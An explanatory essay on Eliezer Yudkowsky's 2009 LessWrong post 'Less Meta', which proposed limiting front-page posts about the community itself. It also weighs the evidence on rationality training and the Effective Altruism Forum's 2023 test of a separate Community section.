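# "Less Meta": Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 call for less talk about the community and more practical work

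## What does "Less Meta" say, and what prompted it?

"Less Meta" is a post of a few paragraphs that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published on 26 April 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog he had opened two months earlier. He thought the site's members spent too much time discussing the site and themselves, and he proposed to limit how many such posts would reach the front page. The post is mostly a moderation notice, but it raises a broader question about how much attention a group with a hard problem to solve should give to itself. AI-safety researchers now have a similar argument about research and strategy.

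LessWrong members use "meta" to describe posts about the site, its community or the way people talk there. An object-level post is about some question in the world. From that April, for example, "What is control theory, and why do you need to know about it?" is object-level, and "LessWrong Boo Vote (Stochastic Downvoting)" is meta. The distinction is harder to make on LessWrong than on most forums because the site's declared subject was thinking. An essay on how people fool themselves is, in a sense, thinking about thinking, but such essays were the site's ordinary business, and Yudkowsky's complaint did not cover them.

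### LessWrong in its first two months

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main contributor. Yudkowsky was working on the safety of future AI. According to the AI Alignment Forum's history of LessWrong, he made less progress than he wanted and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required. From 2007 he posted essays on reasoning almost daily, which became known as the Sequences. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, adds that Yudkowsky moved to a new site after the topics on Overcoming Bias had broadened, with the Sequences as its starting material.

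According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, a test version of Less Wrong went live on 26 February 2009 with posting limited to administrators, and Yudkowsky opened posting to readers on 5 March. In *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (2009), he required 20 karma, meaning 20 upvotes on one's comments. That was a low requirement, and the posts came quickly. The archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, has fifty posts between 13 April and the morning of 25 April, or about four a day.

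Most visitors would not have wanted to read every post, so editors "promoted" some to the front page. The rest appeared only in the "new" list and in the sidebar. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) listed the criteria as substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance, and described the promoted posts as a filtered stream for the casual or busy reader. Promotion determined which posts newcomers saw first and did not affect who could write or comment.

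### A last sequence about communities

The final Sequence, *The Craft and the Community*, ran through March and April and has 31 posts, including "Less Meta". It was about how to build groups that get better at reasoning over time. On LessWrong's index page for the series, which includes his summary of each post, Yudkowsky called the series a list of action items and warnings for people who would set out later, rather than a finished recipe.

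The early posts were about how poor the existing craft was. Yudkowsky wrote that self-described rationalists got less systematic training than a first-dan black belt gets in hitting people, and he asked how anyone could check whether a teacher of rationality was teaching anything. He then asked why atheists, programmers and other nonconformists coordinate so badly and demand so much before they will join a group, and whether humanists could match what churches get out of their members. Later posts covered charity, willpower and the shortage of women in rationalist communities. "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", posted on 21 April, argued that good online communities mostly die because they refuse to defend themselves, and urged LessWrong's users to defend theirs by voting.

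Much of this was already meta by the definition above, and some of it was directly about LessWrong. Readers followed his lead, and GreaterWrong has nineteen posts for 19 to 24 April. Judging by their titles, eight are about the site, its wiki, its voting, local meetings or what members should call themselves. A few others, such as "Spreading the word?", might also count as meta. So roughly two in five posts that week were meta, and the one with by far the most points was Yudkowsky's own.

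In one of the sequence's posts, on causes that benefit when more people reason well, Yudkowsky said that after years of getting bogged down in his own work he had "explicitly recursed on creating rationalists". LessWrong was already one step removed from the problem he cared about most, and discussing LessWrong itself added a second step.

### The complaint

Yudkowsky began "Less Meta" by discussing the sequence. He had made it forward-looking on purpose, because he had put so much effort into the essays and wanted other people's future efforts to build on them. It had also seemed a fitting finale, but he had not foreseen the effect of putting it last. People had just read a month and a half of posts about what a craft of rationality might one day become, and they were talking as if everything he had written since 2007 was a promise about the future, with no practical value in the present.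 He blamed the recency effect, the tendency to give most weight to whatever one heard most recently.

He thought this was plainly wrong, and asked readers to look again at posts more than a couple of months old. They would find plenty of day-to-day advice, including how to use research on evaluability (roughly, the tendency to judge a thing by whichever features are easy to judge) to save money on holiday shopping. He said that even the long detour through quantum mechanics had ended in real-world advice.

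Yudkowsky named nobody who had made this mistake. One candidate is Scott Alexander's "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" of 9 April, the second-highest-scoring post of that month on GreaterWrong's ranking. A comment on *The End of Sequences*, which Yudkowsky posted the day after "Less Meta", partly fits his description. The reader wrote that the value he could get from Yudkowsky lay in the past and that LessWrong was valuable for something in its future. He did not think the essays had been empty promises, though, since he valued the work Yudkowsky had already done.

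Yudkowsky then guessed at why talk of improvement had discouraged people. Schools present students with finished subjects to learn, so students never experience creating a new craft. When he said that rationalists could be doing much better, he had hoped readers would ask how to make progress, but they objected that they weren't doing that well. He introduced this explanation with "I suspect" and gave no evidence for it. It concerns teaching in general, and it would explain the reaction only if his readers were unusually dependent on what school had taught them. That seems unlikely of people who had spent two years reading essays on probability theory for fun.

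Yudkowsky next drew a comparison with his own field. One of the great lessons of AI, he wrote, is that any amount of progress can be made to look slow and dull if someone else makes much grander promises in the newspapers and then fails to keep them. The comparison describes the effect well but fits his own case awkwardly, because Yudkowsky himself had spent March and April telling everyone on LessWrong that vastly more was possible. He half conceded this, admitting that the whole thing was obvious in retrospect but that he hadn't seen it coming.

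Yudkowsky's one-paragraph summary on LessWrong's index page lists the two complaints separately. The sequence had steered people toward "conversation about conversation", and it had made present accomplishment look small. Both problems came from the sequence, but solving the first would not necessarily solve the second, because members of a forum could stop discussing the forum entirely and still think nothing they had achieved was worth much.

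### The order of the closing posts

Yudkowsky had meant to finish with "Go Forth and Create the Art!", in which he hands the unfinished craft over to his readers. When he saw where the discussion was going, he tried to correct its course with what he called a quick add-on, "Practical Advice Backed By Deep Theories", which explains why advice works better with experiments or sound theory behind it. He posted "Less Meta" less than eleven hours later. The times below are in UTC, and the points, from GreaterWrong and LessWrong, include votes cast in the years since.

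| Post | Published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism" | 21 April, 02:44 | 250 |
| "Go Forth and Create the Art!" | 23 April, 01:37 | 90 |
| "Practical Advice Backed By Deep Theories" | 25 April, 18:52 | 71 |
| "Less Meta" | 26 April, 05:38 | 20 |
| "The Craft and the Community" (index) | 26 April, 17:52 | 44 |
| "The End (of Sequences)" | 27 April, 21:07 | 46 |
| "Final Words" | 27 April, 21:12 | 182 |

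"Go Forth" came out three days before "Less Meta", but the index lists it afterward, as the last post of the sequence. People who read the series in its official order therefore reach this forward-looking ending after reading the complaint about such endings in "Less Meta". Yudkowsky evidently still wanted to end the sequence as he had planned.

"Less Meta" has the fewest points of the seven, as one might expect of a housekeeping notice. It also seems to have been left out of the 2015 book of the Sequences, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, whose readers would have had little use for a pledge about a blog's front page. In the book's order, as it appears online in Read the Sequences' *Practical Advice Backed by Deep Theories*, "The Sin of Underconfidence" comes directly after the essay that "Less Meta" originally followed.

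### The rule

Yudkowsky made the proposal in one sentence at the end, asking readers whether it sounded fair. From May onward, after promoting one meta post, he would promote another only if "at least four nonmeta posts have appeared before it".

The natural reading is that at least four promoted posts on other subjects must come between one meta post and the next. If Yudkowsky promoted meta posts as often as this allowed, they would make up one in five promoted posts over the long run. The share can be higher over a short stretch because the first meta post doesn't have to follow four others. Among any *n* consecutive promoted posts, at most (*n* + 4)/5, rounded down, can be meta, which allows two in the first six but only twenty in the first hundred.

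The wording is imprecise. "Appeared" could mean appeared on the front page or appeared anywhere on the site. In late April, members were writing four nonmeta posts about every two days, so if posts anywhere on the site counted, Yudkowsky could have promoted a meta post every other day regardless of what else was on the front page. The context favours the stricter, front-page reading, since the sentence is about promotion. He also didn't define "meta", so he had to judge borderline cases himself. He wrote "I will not promote", although *About Less Wrong* refers to editors in the plural, so strictly speaking he bound only himself.

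The April rule was a mild restriction. In February, while still on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky had decided that the blog was giving too much space to the singularity (the idea that machines smarter than people will transform the world) and too little to rationality. That decision led to a two-month moratorium on discussing the singularity, as PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience record in *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*. The April rule didn't ban any subject. Members could write as many meta posts as they liked, vote them up and argue beneath them for weeks, and one in five could still go on the front page. The start date also left Yudkowsky free to publish and promote his own closing posts first.

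Yudkowsky wanted less talk about LessWrong and its members, and more posts about how to think. His summary on the index page ends: "Time to go back to practical advice and deep theories, then." Practical advice might be a way to get work done despite a weak will, and a deep theory might be the psychology or probability theory that explains why the advice works. He did not tell readers to stop discussing rationality, although the title can give that impression, or to log off and do something else. Other posts from the same weeks make the stronger claim that people learn to think well by working on some problem other than thinking.

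### What readers answered

The replies were mostly friendly, and one consisted of "Praise the Lord!" Another reader agreed completely and said he had considered writing a similar post, but decided against it because it would have been yet another meta post after a long string of them. The people most bothered by meta discussion are the least inclined to add to it, so a forum can drift further into it than most members would like before anyone objects. Someone with authority over the front page can address this by writing one meta post to limit the rest, as Yudkowsky did.

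One reader disliked arbitrary limits on what Yudkowsky could promote, but said he would probably care more if he knew what promoting did. Someone explained that unpromoted posts stay off the front page and gave "Less Meta" as an example, then corrected the comment because an editor had since promoted the post. The reader's objection has some merit, since "Less Meta" doesn't explain why the limit should be four rather than two or ten. But the exchange also suggests that the limit mattered little to regular members, since at least one had been using the site without knowing what the front page was for.

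A third reader thought the rule was fair because it would make the site feel less cliquey to newcomers, and added that limits on user-created content are good in general. Yudkowsky was worried about how existing members spent their time, and had not made the argument about newcomers, who have no stake in a group's opinions of itself and are the people most likely to see only the front page.

In the longest reply, a reader asked about a kind of post the rule did not cover. Posts so far had been finished contributions offering information, advice or reflection, a habit inherited from Overcoming Bias. He wondered whether there could also be posts that only said "I have this problem" and asked for help, or that posed a difficult question without much reflection. He noted that a special comment thread for these would keep the quality of posts high but bury good questions in obscure corners of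 the site. He was told to use the Open Thread, and that the site did not need so many kinds of thread. The Open Thread was a monthly page for topics that no recent post had covered, and it was fairly busy. The user gjm, opening *Open Thread April 2009* (2009), noted that the March one had drawn 69 comments in about a week. But a member who brought a practical problem there would be asking in the comments, which the front page did not show.

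## Why should work on a problem come before talk about method?

In "Less Meta", Yudkowsky asked for practical posts without explaining why practical work should come first. He had already given most of the reasons in other posts from March and April 2009, but he never set them out together. The combined argument is roughly that people find good methods of thinking while trying to do something hard, and learn whether a method is any good by using it on something other than thinking. A group that mostly discusses its own methods will therefore find few new ones and have no way to check the ones it has. Some parts of this argument have much better support than others.

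### Methods as by-products

In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had developed his techniques for his own projects, which is why so many of them are about breaking minds down into simpler parts. An AI researcher needs to do that more than most people. Yudkowsky suspected that people would develop the rest of the art while trying to get something done, perhaps something hard enough to "strain and break your old understanding", and that they couldn't do it by sitting and wondering how to beat akrasia (failing to do what one has decided to do).

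The same post contains a possible reason, though Yudkowsky didn't present it as one. He wrote that people who start thinking about thinking go wrong by default. They accept fake explanations or fall for one brilliant idea that seems to solve everything, he said, and end up inventing psychoanalysis or a new religion. Working on a hard task helps prevent this. An essay based on an empty theory of reasoning can still be popular, but a programmer who tries to apply the theory will soon have a program that doesn't reason.

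The only evidence for this is Yudkowsky's own history, and he said he might be overgeneralising from it. There is also a selection problem, because many people must struggle with a hard problem for years without finding a general method, and they don't write essays about it.

He also made a larger concession, that the next advances might come from studying rationality directly, with no application that anyone considered more important. To some extent this had already happened, since his essays drew heavily on experiments by psychologists whose subject was errors in judgment. One could reply that for a psychologist, human error is a problem in the world like any other. That seems right, but it implies that whether a person's ideas have to hold up against data matters much more than whether the topic is thinking.

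Yudkowsky's own career fits poorly with a strict version of the argument. When his AI work stalled, he deliberately went meta and spent about two years on training rationalists. He could say that the methods came out of the AI work and that he only wrote them up later. But a rule against discussing method until the problem was solved would have ruled out the Sequences. The argument is stronger as a claim about how to divide time between the problem and method, with an exception for people who are stuck, since they lose little by taking an hour away from work that is producing nothing.

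Yudkowsky hoped that people would achieve something "beyond your armchair" and then come back to report what they had learned. One reader doubted that this audience would do it, because he thought most of them were programmers looking for something to read when they should have been working. He thought the main danger was that the site would become "rationalist-porn for daydreamers". He suggested that members each pick a flaw that was holding them back, set a short deadline for fixing it, and write up the result whether or not it had worked. Another reader wanted people to announce their attempts beforehand, as researchers do when they register medical trials, so that failures wouldn't go unreported. Either scheme would have given the site some of the evidence it lacked.

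### Judging a teacher

Yudkowsky argued on 8 April, in *Mandatory Secret Identities*, that if methods need outside work, the people who teach them may need it too. He imagined a student who loves a class on literary criticism and dreams of becoming a famous critic like the professor, without ever writing anything. He also borrowed a joke from the novelist Orson Scott Card, in which a critic tells students that a wine must have a great bouquet. When asked whether this has anything to do with grapes, the critic replies that grapes are for grape-growers. A school of rationality could become similarly cut off from practical work if its best students mainly wanted to found schools of their own.

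He therefore proposed that every instructor should have a "secret identity", by which he meant a day job or other achievement that outsiders would respect, and he gave a formula:

respect as an instructor = min(respect for their rationality teaching, respect for what they have done outside it)

The "min" takes the smaller of the two scores. A brilliant teacher who scores 9 for teaching and 3 for everything else gets a 3, and so does an eminent scientist who scores 3 for teaching and 9 for science. Outside success can limit the overall score but can't make up for poor teaching. Yudkowsky didn't want that limit to be low for everyone but celebrities, so he was willing to count a mathematics professor at a small university, or a programmer who had lived through three failed startups.

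Two of Yudkowsky's earlier posts help explain the rule. "Epistemic Viciousness" takes its title and main idea from Gillian Russell's essay on martial arts. Students of a fighting style rarely get to try it in a real fight, which Yudkowsky calls "data poverty". They have to trust their teacher and the old masters, and the years they have put into training make them reluctant to doubt. "Schools Proliferating Without Evidence" makes a similar point about psychotherapy. Where nobody can measure who does the job well, people gain prestige by inventing another school and attracting students. Yudkowsky contrasted this with happiness research, which got going partly because researchers found several measures of happiness that agreed with one another.

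In another post he sorted possible tests of rationality by how far they could be relied on. A reputational test is a real-world feat, such as running a hedge fund, which shows that a school is in touch with reality but not which of its teachings were responsible. An experimental test is one that researchers can give to a hundred students. An organisational test must be so hard to cheat on that an institution could use it to choose people. The secret identity is a reputational test, the weakest of the three kinds.

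Readers of *Mandatory Secret Identities* saw this weakness at once. One imagined two teachers, John and Mary. John is a world-famous physicist, businessman and writer. Mary has done nothing of note except teach, but her students have better careers than John's and beat them on every test. The reader argued that it would be irrational to study with John. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He replied that anyone who had such measures could drop the secret identity, though he suspected that teachers with outside careers would still do better. Another reader gave a real example, the French music teacher Nadia Boulanger. Her own achievements as a musician were modest beside those of her students, who included Aaron Copland and Philip Glass.

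Students' results are clearly the better measure of a teacher where they exist. But one commenter noted that they come years too late for the first students, who have to choose a teacher on some other basis. Another pointed out that a famous teacher attracts talented students, who would have done well with anybody. A third thought that without proper tests, nobody had grounds for believing that any particular person could teach rationality, so people should develop tests. In 2009 LessWrong had neither tests nor a record of students. People could check a teacher's secret identity in the meantime, but one commenter complained that he had seen no proof that Yudkowsky had done anything of value except teach rationality.

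Scott Alexander went further. He "finally snapped" on reading the post, and the next day he published *Extreme Rationality*, in which he guessed that the correlation between advanced training in rationality and practical success was about 0.1. If so, differences in training would account for about 1% of the variation in success, and a teacher's career would be almost no evidence of how good the teaching was. But Yudkowsky also wanted the rule for its effect on students, and that reason holds even if Alexander guessed correctly. Yudkowsky told one commenter that he was trying to make sure people "write instead of just doing literary criticism". Students who know that teaching can't be their whole career have to use the methods somewhere else.

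### Advice with a theory behind it

Some talk about method is useful, and Yudkowsky tried to say which kind in "Practical Advice Backed by Deep Theories". The text at Read the Sequences opens with the psychologist Seth Roberts, who lost weight on a European holiday while drinking unfamiliar fruit juices. Roberts knew of research, mostly on rats, about how bodies regulate their weight and come to associate flavours with calories. This let him guess why the juice had worked, and he built a general method, the Shangri-La Diet, on that guess. Yudkowsky wrote that if Roberts had not known the research, he would have told his blog's readers to try some amazing juices. A few would have lost weight until their bodies learned to associate the new flavour with calories, and nobody would have heard any more about it.

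The essay's other examples are similar. Someone who only hears that the quality of a meal matters more than the amount will probably forget it. In experiments on memory, people judged an experience by its peak and its end and mostly ignored its length, which gives someone who knows the results a reason to leave the last third of the plate and save dessert for the end. Yudkowsky advised readers who were unsure of themselves to start with experimental results, then move on to causal theories already widely used in a science, and approach mathematics and epistemology "with extreme caution".

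Yudkowsky reported that the diet did nothing for him and that nothing in the theory explained why. The theory helped Roberts invent the advice and extend it to other people, but it wasn't enough to establish whether the advice worked. People made good steel and many other things by trial and error long before anyone understood them. Yudkowsky wanted advice on willpower to come from someone who had both read a great deal of experimental psychology and overcome their own akrasia.

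### How much an hour on method has to return

Time spent on method is worthwhile only if it makes the remaining hours productive enough to make up for the time it took. Suppose a researcher has 100 hours for a project and spends 20 of them on how to go about it. Output per hour over the remaining 80 must then rise by more than 25%, since 80 × 1.25 = 100. In general, spending *m* hours out of *T* on method requires a gain of more than *m*/(*T* − *m*), which is 67% for 40 hours out of 100 and 100% for 50.

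In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when to trust one's own judgment over that of experts and institutions, Yudkowsky advised readers to spend most of their thinking time on the object level, and less than half on how reliable they and other people are. That limit is generous, since someone who spent nearly half their time on the latter would have to almost double their output per hour to come out ahead. He was writing about self-assessment rather than posts about a website, but he had the same worry about attention. In the closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he told readers to worry less about how lowly or impressive they were and to think about "what there is to be done". He admitted that he had no good, repeatable exercises for the skill the book describes. The best he could offer was to bet on everything, so that mistakes would show up quickly.

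A smaller improvement can justify time spent on method when other people can use the result. Suppose the same 20 hours produce a method that serves 50 others, each with 100 hours of work to do. They have 5,000 hours of work between them, so a gain of 0.4% would save as much time as the method took to develop. This is the best defence of what Yudkowsky did when his AI work stalled, because he was writing for many readers.

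The 0.4% assumes, however, that the 50 people take up the method in no time at all. If they have to spend some of their own hours reading about it or arguing over it, the threshold rises quickly:

| Hours each of the 50 spends on the method | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 25.5% |

When each person spends 20 hours, sharing no longer saves time. A guide that one person writes and others absorb in an hour takes little of the group's time. A discussion of method that everybody joins takes about as much time as if they had all worked on method separately, and a forum's threads about itself are usually discussions of this kind.

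The example also assumes that the gain is real and that somebody has measured it, which is difficult when the gain is small. Suppose the standard deviation of people's output is 20% of the average, and 25 of the 50 people try the method while the rest carry on as before. The true gain would have to be about 16% for this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Detecting a gain of 0.4% would take about 39,000 people in each group. A community can therefore be right that a tiny improvement would be worth the effort, yet be unable to tell whether its method has raised output by 0.4% or lowered it by the same amount.

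### Did the training pay off?

In *Extreme Rationality*, Alexander asked how much people gain from the techniques of Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and similar programmes, beyond what an intelligent person who knows some science gets from good sense. He counted benefits such as money, status and scientific discovery, but not the pleasure of understanding things better, which he had often felt himself. When another community member asked people to list what the techniques had done for them, only a handful answered, and most of the answers weren't very practical. Alexander also found no evidence that successful people in history had formally studied reasoning. Alfred Korzybski's followers, who had made a concerted effort to study it earlier in the twentieth century, hadn't produced an unusual number of geniuses.

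His main explanation was akrasia, or weakness of will. He thought willpower usually ran out before rationality did, so more rationality usually wouldn't help, just as adding more of one ingredient to a chemical reaction does nothing once another has run out. Most people also reason well enough about their own business, even if their politics are wild. For a few days he tracked his conscious decisions and found that he almost never used any special technique to make them and didn't reliably carry them out.

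None of this is strong evidence, as Alexander said of his own experiment. A commenter answered him by listing predictably bad decisions that a little more rationality ought to prevent, such as training for years for a career without looking up the odds of getting a job in it. The list is a good reason to expect some benefit, but Alexander had asked who had actually benefited. If Alexander was right, Yudkowsky's claim that the essays were full of practical value looks weaker, and there seems to be more reason to spend fewer hours on method.

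The most serious attempt to do better was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops. Anna Salamon, an early LessWrong member, came to lead it. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky recounts that he and Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort already spent that can't be recovered). Salamon wanted to find volunteers and test an improvised session. Yudkowsky wanted a carefully written script that local groups could use, and they worked on one for about two months. When an experienced organiser finally ran it, it failed miserably. Yudkowsky concluded that one should never carefully craft anything that one could improvise and test immediately. The episode illustrates his own 2009 argument on a small scale, since he was the one who had delayed the test.

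CFAR did try to measure its results. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared 135 participants' survey answers from shortly before their workshop with their answers about a year later. Several measures had improved. A contributor to *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a discussion of the results, highlighted a fall in neuroticism of 0.17 standard deviations, which would take an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. That isn't bad for a workshop of about four days. The largest change was on a measure of whether people's emotions helped them more than hindered them. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that some participants would have become calmer over the year without a workshop. It also covered only people who had chosen to attend and then filled in both surveys.

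Making participants calmer wasn't CFAR's main goal, either. Salamon wrote in *Comment reply* (2022) that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped toward an art of rationality that helps people with "tricky issues such as AI risk". Her best guess was that it had run into much the same barriers as other self-help movements. A commenter on *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact* likewise thought that CFAR had done somewhat poorly on its main goals, though its workshops had generally been good for attendees. CFAR staff have also said that they kept or dropped parts of the workshop according to how useful they personally found them, and paid too little attention to whether those parts led to progress on outside problems. Yudkowsky had described this danger in the posts on martial arts and psychotherapy.

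The harshest criticism of the wider community is in *The Craft & The Community* (2017), a post-mortem on Yudkowsky's invitation to his readers to create an art of rationality. Its author thought that hardly anyone had taken up the invitation, and that the median member was about as successful as they would have been without the community. He blamed the Sequences for appealing to people who prefer reading and debating to doing things, and AI safety and effective altruism for drawing away those who did want to act. His favourite counterexample was Patri Friedman, who criticised LessWrong's lack of practical results, left, and later got an agreement for a floating autonomous zone in French Polynesia. The author called the essay speculation and, like CFAR, had no control group. People like Friedman might have left because they were already inclined to build things.

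Some members still study rationality directly, as Yudkowsky allowed. In *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* (February 2026), which links to *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, the LessWrong user Valentine argues that bad reasoning which resists correction usually survives because it solves a social problem for the person who has it. Someone who keeps starting at the gym and giving up may be getting companionship from the cycle, and might do better by telling nobody about the next attempt. Valentine recommends keeping such insights private at first, looking for the social benefit, and then changing the circumstances that provide it. This may well be true of some people. The evidence for the techniques is that Valentine and some others use them and find them potent, which is weak evidence because the founder of almost any school of psychotherapy could have said the same.

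## Did forums that limited talk about themselves get less of it?

Forums that limited talk about themselves probably got a little less of it, but there is no proof that the limit was the reason at either of the two forums with usable records. In the month after "Less Meta", LessWrong had fewer posts about itself, but it also had fewer posts about everything else. The Effective Altruism Forum tried a stricter limit in 2023 and measured the results. In the first month, engagement with posts about the community fell by about as much as engagement with the whole site.

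### LessWrong after April 2009

The table below gives a rough count of meta posts from 2009, based on their titles. LessWrong Wiki lists the site's posts for that year in order, and GreaterWrong supplies most of the dates. A title is clearly meta if it concerns the site, its wiki or voting, community-building, members' meetings and surveys, or what members should call themselves. Welcome threads count, but the regular threads for open discussion, off-topic chat and quotations don't. "Arguably meta" adds doubtful cases such as "Spreading the word?" and "Rational Groups Kick Ass". The count excludes "Less Meta".

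| | 29 March to 25 April | 26 April to about 23 May |
|---|---|---|
| All titles | 135 | 78 |
| Clearly meta | 20 (15%) | 6 (8%) |
| Clearly or arguably meta | 32 (24%) | 10 (13%) |

The meta share roughly halved on either count. The end of the second period is approximate, but moving it by a few posts changes the result little.

There are several reasons to doubt that Yudkowsky's post caused the fall from 15% to 8%. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eight. He also wrote the post just after an unusual burst of meta discussion, so some decline was likely whatever he did. Seven of the 20 clearly meta titles come from the six days from 19 to 24 April, and without those days the earlier share is 11%. Six of the 20, including two from those six days, were about the wiki, and members had less reason to argue about how to set one up after it went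 live on 6 May.

Yudkowsky also wanted more practical posts, but the number of titles that weren't clearly meta fell from 115 to 72, probably in part because his own near-daily essays had ended. The count can't test his actual rule, which allowed about one in five promoted posts to be meta, because the list doesn't show which posts he promoted. Across the whole site, meta posts were already below that limit, at 15%, before he announced it.

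In December 2009 LessWrong opened a separate thread for discussing the site. Members used it to talk about trolls, language tags, and whether a long post should earn more karma than a funny one-line comment. The opening text left open whether such threads would become the only place for these subjects. A separate thread keeps meta discussion away from people who don't want it, but it also invites more of it from everyone else. One member listed the open thread, the meta thread and two threads for quotations, and concluded that the site needed a forum.

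By 2011 the site had a prominent section called Main and a less prominent one called Discussion, and a long-standing member complained that posts were becoming increasingly meta. His examples were posts on how to be rational and how to overcome akrasia. He missed posts that applied rationality to philosophy, values and the future, and said nearly all of them had moved to Discussion. But Yudkowsky had called for a return to practical advice in "Less Meta", and advice on akrasia was close to that. Some readers thought the member had the terms backwards, because they considered advice on daily life applied and the philosophy meta. Others agreed with him, and one suggested that authors try writing without the word "rationality".

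A reader in the same discussion passed on an observation from a meeting in Paris that the more prominent parts of LessWrong had worse content. Comments were better than Discussion posts, which were better than posts in Main. He thought authors expected many clever critics in Main, so they posted only what nobody could object to, such as a call to be more alert to bias in everyday life. This is one person's impression, but if he was right, making the front page more selective could have encouraged the general talk about rationality that its critics disliked.

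LessWrong now sorts old posts as well as new ones. *What isn't the wiki for?* (Crowley, 2009) contributed to one of that April's arguments about the wiki, and it now carries the labels "Site Meta" and "Personal Blog", the latter for posts that are not on the front page. LessWrong therefore classifies each post individually instead of using the ratio Yudkowsky had proposed.

### Why votes favour posts about the community

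Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Its members work on subjects including malaria, farm animals and the risks of AI, and many of them discuss this work on the Effective Altruism Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) maintains. The Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong. In January 2023 the Forum's staff argued that its voting system gave posts about the community an unintended advantage.

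Their explanation is that more people have opinions about the community than about any one specialty. A specialist in farm-animal welfare and a forecaster may have nothing to say about each other's work, but both belong to the community and have opinions about it. Suppose 1,000 people visit the front page. Only 100 of them can follow a technical post on vaccines, and half of those vote for it, which gives it 50 votes. A post about the Forum's font makes sense to 900, and if a tenth of them vote for it, it gets 90. The font post ranks higher, even though the people who understood it were only a fifth as likely to vote for it.

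The ranking then adds to the advantage, because posts with more karma stay on the front page longer and collect more votes. The ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. Newcomers who looked at the top posts to see what the movement cared about would have got a distorted picture, and authors might gradually have learned that quick posts about the community brought more appreciation than months of research.

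The effect also occurs within community discussion. A thread about fonts will attract more people than one about improving fact-checking, which probably matters more but is harder to have a view on. The staff therefore thought that votes would be skewed regardless of how much attention the community deserved. They disagreed about whether members cared too much about the community.

Several users defended the votes. One argued that a high score is a useful sign to general readers that a post is interesting and accessible, and that the real problem is the low scores of good specialist posts. Another noted that most work on global development and animal welfare happens outside the movement, so a technical post might get better criticism elsewhere, while the Forum is the natural place to discuss the community. That argument is fair for economics papers, which have journals and seminars, but weaker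 for subjects that few people outside the movement study. One user's habits fitted the staff's account well. He wanted to read technical posts but mostly read community posts because they took less energy, and he saved nearly all his upvotes for the technical ones.

### The test of February and March 2023

The staff had already tried gentler measures. Users could choose to see fewer posts on any topic, but most never changed the default settings. Separate subforums attracted little discussion, perhaps because the whole Forum had fewer than 10,000 monthly users, of whom 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented.

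On 10 February 2023, *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023) announced a test of about a month. Posts that mattered mainly through their effect on the community would move from the front page's main list to a separate section further down, which showed three at a time. Comments on them would also disappear from the front page's feed of recent discussion. Only moderators and their helpers could apply the "Community" label, since authors might want to avoid it. Readers could restore the old arrangement in their settings.

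This was stricter than Yudkowsky's limit, which allowed some meta posts. One user had suggested capping the number of community posts on the front page, much like the 2009 rule, but the resemblance seems coincidental.

On 21 March, *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* (Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues, 2023) reported that total engagement during the test was 7% lower than in the previous month, and that engagement with Community posts was 8% lower. These figures imply that Community posts' share of engagement hardly changed. If it was 40% before the test, it would have fallen to 39.6%. The 40% is a reasonable guess, because CEA (2023) reported that other posts took up 60% of the time people spent on posts in roughly the first half of 2023.

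Users nonetheless liked the change. The staff held at least 20 interviews and received 45 responses to a short survey, which included a rating of the change from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive):

| Rating | Share of the 45 responses |
|---|---|
| 7 | 22% |
| 6 | 38% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 1 | 2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the responses were favourable, and the average was about 5.3. But only 45 people answered, a tiny part of the readership, and anyone who had disliked the change enough to leave was unlikely to be among them. The staff had used the engagement figures mainly to check that nothing had gone badly wrong. They kept the section but collapsed it by default, so readers had to open it to see the posts. In April they let users hide it altogether. Lizka and colleagues called it a "bandaid" on wider problems with the Forum, and Lizka wished she had written down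 concrete predictions beforehand.

### What the figures can show

A reader, Joshua Blake, asked whether the staff had considered A/B testing, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. He pointed out that comparing engagement before and after a change can't show what the change caused. This matters a great deal here because the test followed the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and other scandals over the winter. People would probably have spent less time on posts about the community as the news died down, wherever those posts appeared. Or interest may still have been high in February, and the section may have held back an increase.

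Jeff Kaufman, who had worked on such experiments, replied that each user should stay in the same group throughout, and warned that a single heavy commenter could distort the totals. JP Addison of the Forum's staff said they had been tempted to test one specific change this way, but not the complete redesign released with the results. A change like the Community section is also harder to test because both groups would be reading and voting on the same posts. If half the users saw community posts prominently and kept the threads busy, the other half would find busier threads too. Randomising users could show whether the section changed what individuals clicked on, but the staff would learn much less about what happens to the discussion when everyone has it.

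Another reader, Ben Millwood, noticed a tension in the results. Users were pleased to be spending less time on posts they regretted reading, while the staff were reassured that such posts hadn't lost much attention. Both could be true if the total hours stayed the same but now came from people who had sought out those discussions. The staff tentatively thought the discussions had improved. But the published figures don't separate deliberate reading from regretted reading, so nobody can tell whether the readership changed in this way.

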